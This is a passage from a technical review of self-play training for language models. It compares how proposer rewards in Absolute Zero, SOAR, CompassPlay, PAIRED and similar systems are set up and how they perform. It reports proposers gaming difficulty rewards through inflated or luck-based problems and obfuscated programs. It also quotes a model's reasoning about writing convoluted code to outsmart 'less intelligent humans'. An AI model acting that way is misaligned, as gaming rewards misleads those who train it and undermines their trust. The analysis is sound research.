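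The main comparison is with models trained on human-written problems. After training, the 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 problems in mathematics and science. In coding, it scored 0.3 points higher than the best of the other models. In mathematics, it scored 39.1, behind three models trained mainly on mathematics, the best of which scored 45.8.

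These models started from different base models, though. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used human-written problems, started from the ordinary 7B model and reached 48.6, while Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same model. Starting from the coder model, Absolute Zero did better than two versions of AceCoder, which were trained on 22,000 coding problems and reached 42.4 and 44.3. On Llama, human-written mathematics problems added 4.5 points and self-play added 3.2. So at this scale, self-made Python tasks are roughly as good as tens of thousands of human-written problems, which is impressive even though the results don't show that they are better.

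"Zero data" in the paper's title refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and people wrote the proposer's prompt, including its suggested topics, such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming.

Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, points to results showing that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are spurious. If so, some of the gains in the table might have come from almost any reinforcement learning. The Llama gain is somewhat reassuring, but it is also the smallest.

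### How much training the proposer adds

To see which parts of the system mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the ordinary 7B model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Training for the solver role only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
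| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Without proposer training, the system improved by 5.6 points instead of 7. The proposer in that version still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared weights, but it got no reward for setting good problems. Zhao and colleagues concede that proposer training may not be the most critical part of the system for now. They suspect that the two roles interfere with each other inside one network.

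Removing the six past examples lowered the score more, by 3 points. Those examples are meant to make the proposer write something different each time. Variety seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty, although each row gives a single score, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs.

The later paper *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the proposer, includes three runs of Absolute Zero from the 7B coder model and one run that trained only the solver. On coding tests close to the training tasks, full self-play averaged 56.9 and solver-only training 55.0, up from 46.6 before training. In mathematics, the scores were 47.7 and 48.0, up from 40.5. The standard deviation across the three full runs was 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics. In these runs, training the proposer helped slightly in coding and not in mathematics, where the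 original experiment had found most of its benefit. Even the coding difference is uncertain because there was only one solver-only run.

Training the proposer can matter much more than it did in Absolute Zero, where the effect was small. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to optimization problems, where the goal is to find the best choice under a set of constraints. Accuracy over six benchmarks was 90.3 percent with a trained proposer and 84.3 percent without.

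Absolute Zero's problems changed during training. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and had both the trained 7B coder model and its original version answer each one eight times. The later questions were harder, but if the ablations are right, the extra difficulty did little to help the solver.

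Some proposed problems look more complicated than they are. In one abduction task that Zhao and colleagues print, the proposer sets out to write a problem that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning". Its program fills a matrix in a zigzag pattern and includes long comments about prime checks and other transformations that it never carries out. But the program uses only the length of the input list, so any list of 20 items is a correct answer. During training, the Llama version wrote in its reasoning as proposer that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to outsmart machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and treat it as a safety concern. It is also a fairly direct response to being prompted to write difficult problems and rewarded for them.

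### Changes that did not help

An appendix to the paper lists the ideas that failed. One was to make the proposer build new programs out of one to three earlier ones, so that the problems would get progressively harder, but the model often wrote a program that just called an old one and returned its result. Adding a fourth task, predicting which error a faulty program would raise, made no noticeable difference.

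Zhao and colleagues also tried starting the store with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as without those programs, and mathematics scores were lower. Extra rewards for complicated programs, or for programs unlike the examples in the prompt, had no significant effect. When they favoured recent examples in drawing from the store, they saw signs of collapse.

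Removing comments from the proposer's programs significantly lowered performance, even though it should have made the tasks harder and so, perhaps, more useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments are the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and that hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Removing global variables (values defined outside the main function) also lowered performance, even though they sometimes gave away the answer. The final system therefore keeps them and trains partly on tasks that reveal the answer.

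Both roles can benefit from hints under these rewards, because the proposer earns nothing from a task that the solver never gets right. This part of the game is cooperative, so the two roles could develop private conventions like those in Hanabi. The paper doesn't test for them, but the gains on outside benchmarks suggest that they didn't become dominant.

### Limits of the evidence

The runs lasted only 500 steps. With 64 proposals per step for each of three task types, the proposer could write at most 96,000 tasks, a small fraction of the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. On tests close to the training tasks, the 7B and 14B coder models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model seemed to have levelled off. A longer run might have brought further gains or revealed problems that do not appear within 500 steps. It is also unclear whether the solver gained new abilities or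 became more reliable at using old ones, though Chae and colleagues argue for the second.

All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Very small models may struggle to take part in the loop. Wingard and two teammates tried to reproduce the method in about five days, using a 3B model and a single family of modular arithmetic problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs. But until around step 180, the proposer mostly failed to write problems in the required format, so the system used problems prepared in advance. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model could reliably write usable problems, and accuracy dropped when it learned the format.

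Absolute Zero also covers a narrow range of tasks. It produces both the problem and its answer key by running one short function, and few questions that people care about come in that form. Even ordinary software is harder to mark, because the marking usually relies on unit tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) places Absolute Zero among early successes on synthetic tasks that are easy to check, and argues that these successes leave the wider usefulness of self-play unclear.

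The checks also allow the long multiplication that Brown warned about. A program that returns `a * b` for two 30-digit inputs runs without errors, uses no banned module and gives the same result every time. If the solver gets the product right once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, the highest reward possible with eight attempts.

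## Paying the proposer for difficulty, and what that pays for

Absolute Zero's proposer gets a difficulty reward, which depends only on the solve rate, whatever the problem is about. The proposer can therefore earn the top reward with long multiplication. Calculating a difficulty reward takes only a few attempts by the solver and some arithmetic. However, the formula can favour the wrong difficulty, and the solver may still learn nothing from a problem of the right difficulty.

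### Three formulas

Zhao and colleagues give the proposer a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or zero if s is 0 or 1. R-Zero uses 1 − 2|s − ½|. It trains without an answer key, so its s is instead the share of the solver's attempts that give its most frequent answer, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains. A third formula, s(1 − s), is called learnability.

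| Solve rate | 1 − s, with 0 at both ends | 1 − 2\|s − ½\| | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How a formula's reward varies with difficulty matters more than how large the reward is, because updates like Absolute Zero's rescale the rewards before using them. R-Zero's formula and learnability both give the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time, though learnability falls off more slowly. Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver has managed at least once, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favors tasks of moderate difficulty.

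Learnability comes from research on agents that find their way through mazes and rooms, where a program chooses which layouts, or levels, the agent trains on. If the program chooses levels only to make the agent fail, it often produces levels with no route to the goal. The usual remedy was to choose levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An impossible level has no regret, since no agent could do better. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible policy, so in practice the methods estimated regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the estimates were poor at identifying levels the agent could solve only sometimes, and that much of the training was on levels the agent had already mastered.

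Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, and credit the formula to Tzannetos and colleagues. One argument for it is that p is the chance of having a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues also derived it for two simple learning settings, in which choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The formula is also the variance of a single attempt scored as 0 or 1, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. By default, the method of Rutherford and colleagues tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p) and draws half of its training levels from those. It beat the existing methods in all four of their test domains.

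That is good evidence that learnability works for choosing among random levels. A trained proposer is a harder test because it can change the problems themselves to raise their learnability scores, and so can exploit any gap between learnability and actual learning.

### What eight attempts can measure

The system never sees the solver's true chance of success, p. It sees only s, measured over n attempts, and this changes what the 1 − s reward pays for. The average reward for a problem follows in three steps:

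1. The average of s is p, so without the rule about zeros the proposer would earn 1 − p on average.
2. When all n attempts fail, the rule takes away a reward of 1. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. (When all n succeed, 1 − s is already 0.)
3. The expected reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The proposer's expected reward is largest when 1 − p = n^(−1/(n − 1)). With the eight attempts that Absolute Zero uses, the proposer does best with a problem that the solver gets right 26 percent of the time. With 64 attempts, that figure falls to 6 percent.

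| True chance of success | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Measuring the solve rate with more attempts therefore pushes the proposer toward harder problems, because the peak of the expected reward moves toward zero. Absolute Zero rewards moderately hard problems partly because it uses so few attempts. Learnability avoids this problem because its expected value, (1 − 1/n)·p(1 − p), peaks at p = 1/2 for any number of attempts above one.

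Some systems, including one that trains on planted software bugs, penalize the proposer when every attempt at a problem fails. With eight attempts per problem, even a full-point penalty raises the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward only from 26 to 33 percent.

The reward is also very noisy for hard problems. When p = 0.05, the solver fails all eight attempts 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸ = 0.66), and the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is usually 0.875. The average is 0.29, about the same as for a problem that the solver gets right 71 percent of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance of wrongly giving such a problem zero drops below 4 percent, but this takes eight times as much compute and rewards the proposer most for problems with a solve rate of 6 percent.

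A solve rate of zero doesn't mean that a problem is unsolvable. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected competition problems that a small Llama model had failed in all 128 attempts. When they gave the model 32 more attempts at each, it solved 7.5 percent of the problems from one collection.

Even problems that are out of reach may not stay there. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that under most existing reinforcement learning methods a model learns nothing from questions it always fails, but other kinds of training can make them solvable. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a student model learning to repair software practised for 12 steps on solutions written by a separate teacher model. It then succeeded some of the time on three of five tasks that it had always failed before. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models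 Without RL* (2026) used no teacher, and trained a 4B model on single software tasks that it had failed 64 times out of 64, using only the model's own reflections on its failed attempts. After 40 updates, the solve rate was 1.8 percent on one task and 3.3 percent on another. These experiments are small, but they suggest that the zero rule, which is needed because some problems are unsolvable, also discourages the proposer from setting some useful ones.

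### Making the same problem bigger

The zero rule does nothing about problems that are merely larger. Brown's example of long multiplication makes a convenient model. To multiply two d-digit numbers by hand, a solver has to work out d² products of single digits. Suppose that it gets each one right with probability q, that one slip spoils the answer, and that carrying and adding never go wrong. The solve rate is then

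s = q^(d²)

and the proposer can reach any solve rate it likes by choosing d:

| Accuracy on each step (q) | Digits for a solve rate of one half | Digits for the highest expected 1 − s reward, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 26 | 37 |
| 0.9999 | 83 | 117 |
| 0.99999 | 263 | 369 |

A solver that makes one error per thousand steps gets 26-digit products right about half the time. Once training on these products has cut its error rate to one in ten thousand, it gets 93 percent of them right, and the proposer moves on to 83 digits. Each tenfold drop in the error rate roughly triples the length of the numbers. The proposer never has to produce another kind of problem, and anyone watching the training would see a solve rate near one half and a steady rise in difficulty. Every formula in the first table has this weakness because they all depend only on s.

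In practice, a limit on response length would stop the numbers from growing. Absolute Zero limits each response to 8,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and long multiplication of two 83-digit numbers takes 6,889 single-digit products. But the proposer could then lengthen something else, such as a list or a chain of conditions. The training would still have some value, since a solver that makes fewer slips will do better at any long calculation, but it wouldn't teach the solver any new mathematics.

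A different reward can discourage this if people know what makes a problem in their field interesting. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* does this for optimization problems, which are easy to pad with extra variables and constraints. Its proposer reward is a product of three factors:

R = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 0 unless the problem has a finite best solution that standard software can find. Correctness is lower if the proposer's own code gives the wrong answer. Structure combines five scores, including measures of how many variables the problem actually uses and how closely its constraints depend on each other. Duplicated parts lower the structure score. The target for structure changes during training, based on recent problems that the solver found moderately hard, so the solve rate still has some influence. In the paper's comparison, this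 reward worked better than one based on the solve rate. However, it relies on a human definition of good structure, which is much easier to write for linear programs than for mathematics as a whole.

*Frontier Learning*, presented in 2026, uses this weakness deliberately. People supply programs that generate problems, and the system searches those programs' settings for problems that the model solves only some of the time. Making the same problem bigger is harmless there, because people have already decided which kinds of problem are worth practising.

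### Problems with random answers

A problem with a random answer can keep earning reward without growing. Suppose the proposer asks which of four cards a computer is about to draw, and the computer draws again for each attempt. Any guess is right a quarter of the time. Absolute Zero's expected reward peaks at almost exactly that solve rate, so the problem earns about 0.65 on average, which is about the most any problem can earn. The solver can't get better at guessing, so the expected reward never falls. The proposer could produce any other solve rate between 0 and 1 by changing the number of cards and their odds.

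A coin flip does the same for the other two formulas. Its variance is 0.25, the highest possible learnability, because the formula doesn't distinguish an unreliable skill from an unpredictable answer. Under R-Zero's formula, the proposer doesn't need to flip the coin, because the question earns the full reward of 1 if the solver's guesses split evenly between heads and tails.

Absolute Zero's checks for random behaviour would catch most programs of this kind. But a program can be unpredictable to the solver without being random. It could scramble its input thoroughly and return the remainder when the result is divided by 4. The same input always gives the same output, so the program passes. A solver that can't follow the scrambling can only guess among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and if it spreads its guesses evenly, its solve rate is again a quarter. The verifier grades the answers accurately, but the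 update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

### Paying for what the solver learns

Zhao and colleagues define the ideal proposer reward as the improvement expected from training on a task, and they use 1 − s as a stand-in. A more direct approach is to reward learning progress, which is the solver's score after training minus its score before. *CompassPlay* cites work from 2017 that used learning progress to decide which tasks a learner should practise.

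Rewarding the proposer for the solver's learning progress removes the reward for the card question, because practice doesn't improve the solver's guesses. Multiplication still gets a large reward if progress is measured on the proposer's own problems. In the model above, a solver that goes from one slip in a thousand to one in ten thousand improves on 26-digit products by 43 percentage points. Progress has to be measured on target problems, a fixed set of real problems that the training is meant to solve. Multiplication is then rewarded only as far as it helps with those.

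### Measured improvement on hard problems

Sundaram and colleagues built such a reward into a system called SOAR. The proposer, here the "teacher", and the solver, the "student", both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The target problems come from MATH and HARP, two collections of competition problems, and include only those that the model failed 128 times out of 128. This left 719 problems from MATH and 1,428 from HARP. Half were for training and half for the final test. One round of training goes as follows:

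1. The teacher writes 256 questions with its own answers, which nobody checks. The system divides them into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on its questions for ten short steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the student's accuracy before training, and all 64 questions in the set receive the same reward.
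4. The system normally discards the copies. If the average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, however, one of the copies trained on the best set becomes the new student, and the system saves that set.

The teacher has no access to the hard problems, so it can't copy them. It has to learn from the rewards alone what kind of practice helps.

To test the saved questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. As a comparison, they trained another teacher with the 1 − s reward, measured over 32 attempts. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that the students solved within one attempt or within 32:

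| What the student trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and questions from the 1 − s teacher | 1.0 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's saved questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 real problems from MATH | 2.1 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

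SOAR's questions helped, and extra computation doesn't explain all of the gain. A student that made four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem during training reached only 12.4 percent within 32 attempts. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that SOAR hadn't trained on. Students trained with them solved 10.6 or 12.0 percent within 32 attempts, depending on which collection the questions came from, compared with 6.9 percent for students trained on hard problems alone.

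However, SOAR's best success rate for a single attempt on MATH is only 1.7 percent. Results also varied a lot across runs. For 32 attempts on MATH, the standard deviation was 5.3 points with SOAR's questions and 7.5 with the 1 − s teacher's, so the 4.8-point gap between them is less certain than it looks.

Teachers trained with the 1 − s reward wrote much less varied questions. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct questions a set contains. Sets of 128 questions scored 34.9 before the teacher had any training and 32.0 or 34.7 after training with the new reward, but only 10.8 after training with 1 − s. This is expected from a difficulty reward, because once the proposer has found one kind of question with the right solve rate, it gets no extra reward for writing other kinds. One of the three 1 − s teachers wrote questions that led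 to little or no student progress on any of the three collections, though another did well.

The 1 − s teachers also answered more of their own questions correctly, about 55 percent compared with only about a third for SOAR, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same judge rated 63 percent of SOAR's saved questions as well posed. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a student that is stuck, varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers. Some untrained teachers also produced very useful sets of questions, but less reliably, so the reward seems mainly to have made the teacher more consistent.

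SOAR's biggest drawback is the amount of compute it needs. Each round requires 16 small training runs, and a full run lasts up to 200 rounds. It used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, and kept at most 256 questions. On MATH, 128 ordinary problems from the collection's own training set worked slightly better than SOAR's questions, so the method makes sense only where no such problems exist.

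The reward is also imprecise. The threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about two thirds of one extra problem solved out of 64, and a useless question receives the same reward as the best one in its set.

### The direction in which a problem moves the solver

*CompassPlay* tries to estimate learning progress without actually training any copies. It uses gradients. A gradient has one number for each of the solver's weights, which gives how fast the loss, a measure of error, changes with that weight. Training moves the weights a small step, η, against the gradient. Let g be the gradient for a proposed problem with a correct answer, and r the gradient for a set of reference problems with known solutions. A small step on the proposed problem then lowers the loss L on the reference problems by about

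L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η(g · r)

where θ stands for the solver's weights and g · r is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practising the proposed problem should also help with the reference problems.

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and r, (g · r)/(|g||r|), which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the solver had only two weights and r were (1, 0). Problems with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, would both have a cosine of 0.6, but their products with r would be 0.6 and 6. With the plain product, the proposer could therefore raise its reward by finding problems with large gradients. In single test runs, the cosine reward led to average scores of 58.3 in coding and 48.1 in mathematics late in training, compared with 56.0 and 45.2 for the plain product. But with the cosine, a problem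 with a tiny gradient in the right direction earns the maximum reward while teaching the solver almost nothing. *CompassPlay* still filters by solve rate, rewarding only problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

The main experiment repeated Absolute Zero's training on the 7B coder model with the new reward. The reference set was 32 problems from MATH, and the proposer never saw them. Over three runs, average accuracy late in training was 58.4 percent in coding, 1.5 points higher than with the 1 − s reward, and 50.4 percent in mathematics, 2.7 points higher. The coding gain looks reliable because the runs differed little. The mathematics gain could be partly luck, because the three *CompassPlay* runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Absolute Zero, whose proposer had no real mathematics problems to guide it.

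Calculating the gradients made a training run about a third more expensive, at 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. At equal cost, the two rewards are much closer:

| GPU-hours used | Coding, *CompassPlay* | Coding, 1 − s | Mathematics, *CompassPlay* | Mathematics, 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| 40 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| 60 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| 69 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
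| End of run | 59.2 (95 hours) | 57.6 (71 hours) | 50.6 (95 hours) | 47.9 (71 hours) |

*CompassPlay* pulls ahead only near the end. The 1 − s runs stopped at 71 hours, so it is unknown whether they would have kept up.

The same paper rebuilt SOAR for these coding tasks. After 20 rounds and 109 GPU-hours, the model scored 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics, lower than before training. This was a single run with a tenth of the original number of rounds and several changes to the method, so it is weak evidence about how well SOAR can work. It does confirm that the reward takes a lot of compute and is coarse, with only two to four different values across the 256 problems in each round.

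*CompassPlay* also tested its reward on theorem proving in Lean, where other systems use a separate model to judge whether a problem is relevant. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. There were no outside reference problems, so the gradient for the old theorem's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match that gradient is to write the same theorem again. Of the problems that qualified for a reward, 78 percent were exact copies with different names by iteration 39, compared with 0.3 percent under the 1 − s reward.

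The remedy was to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J measures how much wording the two theorems share. Exact copies then received no reward and nearly disappeared. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the 1 − s reward. It had passed 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652. A reward for novelty alone did worse than 1 − s, so the gradient was contributing. However, each figure comes from a single run, and a repeat could reverse a lead of only 21 theorems.

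## Keeping out unsolvable and ambiguous problems

The usual guard against unsolvable problems is to give the proposer no reward when every attempt fails. This also discourages some very hard but solvable problems, and it lets through ambiguous questions if the solver sometimes happens to match the answer key. Researchers have therefore either changed the rules so that a problem counts only if someone has solved it, or added a filter, called a gate, between the proposer and the solver to select which problems enter training.

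### Doing the task before setting it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had a proposer called Alice set tasks by carrying them out. Alice and the solver, Bob, are separate networks that take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world, such as a maze with a light switch, a key and a door. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the world resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice left it. In the "reverse" version, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to restore the original state. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

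R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ · t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. Each episode has a limit of t_max steps, and when Bob fails, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. With a limit of 80 steps, which the maze experiments used, this gives:

| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −10γ |
| 10 | 25 | 15γ | −25γ |
| 10 | fails, counts as 70 | 60γ | −70γ |
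| 30 | fails, counts as 50 | 20γ | −50γ |
| 40 | fails, counts as 40 | 0 | −40γ |

Alice can't set an impossible task, because she can propose a state only by reaching it. The reward formula alone wouldn't keep such tasks out, since Alice gets the most reward when Bob fails. In the repeat version, Bob starts from the same place with the same body, so he can always succeed by copying Alice's moves. The formula also subtracts Alice's own steps from her reward, which favors short tasks, so she does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

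In the zero-sum game between a proposer and a solver, an unsolvable problem and a useless solver could form an equilibrium. Here the equilibrium requires a good solver, at least in a small world where moves have predictable results and Bob can always return or start again:

1. Suppose Alice earns something from a task. Then Bob is slower at it than Alice, and could do better by taking a faster route. So in equilibrium Alice earns nothing.
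2. Suppose Bob is slower than necessary at some task. Then Alice could set it, take the fastest route and earn something, which contradicts step 1.
3. So Bob must know the fastest route between any two states.

The argument fails in the reverse version if some moves can't be undone. Alice could step off a ledge and stop, and Bob would fail every time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limited that version to worlds where actions are nearly reversible. They also found that Alice's tasks could be narrow. In a world with a swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction, because the reward favors the single highest-reward task over a range of tasks.

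*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea to train a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. Alice earned 5 points if Bob failed and 1 for a valid goal, with a penalty of 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area. Whenever Bob failed, Bob also learned to imitate the moves that had worked for Alice. This lets the solver learn from a task it has never solved, which the usual reward can't do.

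Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, applied the same rule to language models that act in text-based worlds or operate apps. The proposer looks around, announces a task and then has to complete it. The system saves the resulting state and uses it as the answer key. It can also save intermediate states, which give the solver partial credit. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks completed after three kinds of training:

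| Training | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld (science tasks) | AppWorld (apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without doing them | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Proposer completes each task first | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| The same, with partial credit | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Without the rule, the ScienceWorld model ended up slightly worse than before training, when it completed 7.0 percent of tasks. But the system in the first row also had no completed task to compare answers against, so it used the solver's most common final state as the answer key. The gain from the first row to the second therefore comes from some combination of solvable tasks and better marking.

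Describing the task in words also brings back some ambiguity. The robot's goal was an exact arrangement of objects, but a language-model proposer might send a friend 20 dollars and describe the task as "send some money". A solver that sent 10 dollars would fail. Liu and colleagues reject tasks that name an app or object the proposer never touched. This filter catches some mismatches but not this one.

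*Search Self-play* (2025) uses a similar test for questions that require searching for information. The solver must first answer each question using the documents the proposer found, because the proposer could otherwise win by asking incorrect questions. The solver then makes its real attempt without those documents.

### Paying for the gap between two solvers

A proposer doesn't have to solve its own problems if another solver can. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a system called PAIRED, in which a proposer designs mazes for two solvers. The protagonist is the solver that the training is meant to improve, and the antagonist is the proposer's ally. The proposer and the antagonist both earn

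regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

and the protagonist earns the negative of this. If nobody can reach the goal, both scores are zero and so is the regret. The invented solve rates from the earlier zero-sum example, with the weak solver as protagonist and the strong one as antagonist, show the difference:

| Problem | Protagonist's solve rate | Antagonist's solve rate | Reward under 1 − s | Reward under PAIRED |
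|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine exercise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Competition problem | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unsolvable problem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer and the antagonist act as one player, and the protagonist loses whatever they gain. So even with the changed reward, this is still a two-player zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem applies. Dennis and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium where the proposer and antagonist jointly play their best reply, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof doesn't show that training reaches that equilibrium.

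In Labyrinth, a maze designed by people, solvers trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 percent of trials. Solvers whose proposer only tried to make them fail reached it in 10 percent, and solvers trained on random mazes never did. In Maze, also designed by people, the PAIRED solvers succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups never did.

Regret is only as good as the antagonist, however. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues measured it as the antagonist's best attempt minus the protagonist's average. Suppose that attempts score 0 or 1, that both solvers have the same chance of success, p, and that each makes n attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected reward is

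1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

This equals Absolute Zero's expected reward. When the solvers are equally able, PAIRED's measure therefore rewards difficulty, and like Absolute Zero's it also rewards problems that are solved by luck. The question about the four cards earns the same reward under both, although neither solver is better at guessing.

Measuring regret perfectly would not solve everything either, because some regret can't be reduced. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a corridor that ends in a junction, with the goal hidden on the left or the right. The solver earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so guessing earns 0 on average. The best policy for either version earns 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the solver trains. In ordinary mazes, where the solver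 could still improve, the regret is at most 0.9. A proposer that maximizes regret will therefore keep setting the junctions.

In their experiments, a method that selected random levels by their exact regret trained almost entirely on the junctions and did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the solver had to find the correct one of 64 levers. The answer was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. The method trained almost only on the hidden version, where random guessing is the best policy, and the solver then did badly even when the answer was visible. Beukman and colleagues fixed this by periodically setting aside levels that look the same to the solver as those it has already trained on.

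They designed these tests to produce the problem, and they note that it has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks used imperfect estimates of regret. The problem is a more natural concern for questions written in words, because a question can leave out a necessary fact. The solver can then only guess, while anyone who knows the fact can answer.

*SPADE* (2026) adapts PAIRED to language models without a second solver. The same model attempts each problem with and without a hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two average scores. The reward is small when both scores are high, because the model has mastered the problem, and when both are low, because the problem is probably intractable. But if the hint contained a fact missing from the problem, the reward would be large even though the solver would have nothing to learn.

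### A setter that has to answer its own question

*SAGE*, a poster at the ICLR Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement (*Accepted Papers*, 2026), combines the roles of proposer and antagonist. One copy of a model, the "Setter", writes a problem and predicts the answer. The Setter gets a positive reward only if its answer is correct and a second copy fails to solve the problem. A problem with no correct answer therefore gets no positive reward, as long as answers are marked correctly.

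If the setter is right with probability a, and the solver independently with probability b, the setter earns the reward with probability a(1 − b). When both probabilities equal p, this becomes p(1 − p), the learnability formula. Requiring the setter to answer therefore moves the highest expected reward to problems with a solve rate of one half, without a special rule for problems that are never solved. It still rewards long multiplication and luck, since the four-card question earns 0.19 out of a possible 0.25.

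*SAGE* trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and reported gains of up to 10 percent on MATH, 8 percent on MBPP (short Python exercises) and 6 percent on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Training on code also improved mathematics, and training on mathematics improved coding. Removing the opponent while still checking answers by execution reduced the improvement by 40 to 70 percent. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they stopped training Absolute Zero's proposer, but removing the opponent is a larger change to the game. In the programming version, Python supplied the answers. The mathematics version relied on an external language model to mark them, so its guarantee against unsolvable problems is weaker.

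These games all restrict problems to what some current model can do. PAIRED's proposer gets no reward for a true theorem that no available model can prove, just as it gets none for a false one. The limit can rise as the models improve, and it isn't strict, because producing a problem together with its solution may be easier than solving it. For example, Alice can reach a state by accident, and a setter can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. But in general these proposers can't set problems far beyond the ability of every model.

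### A gate before training

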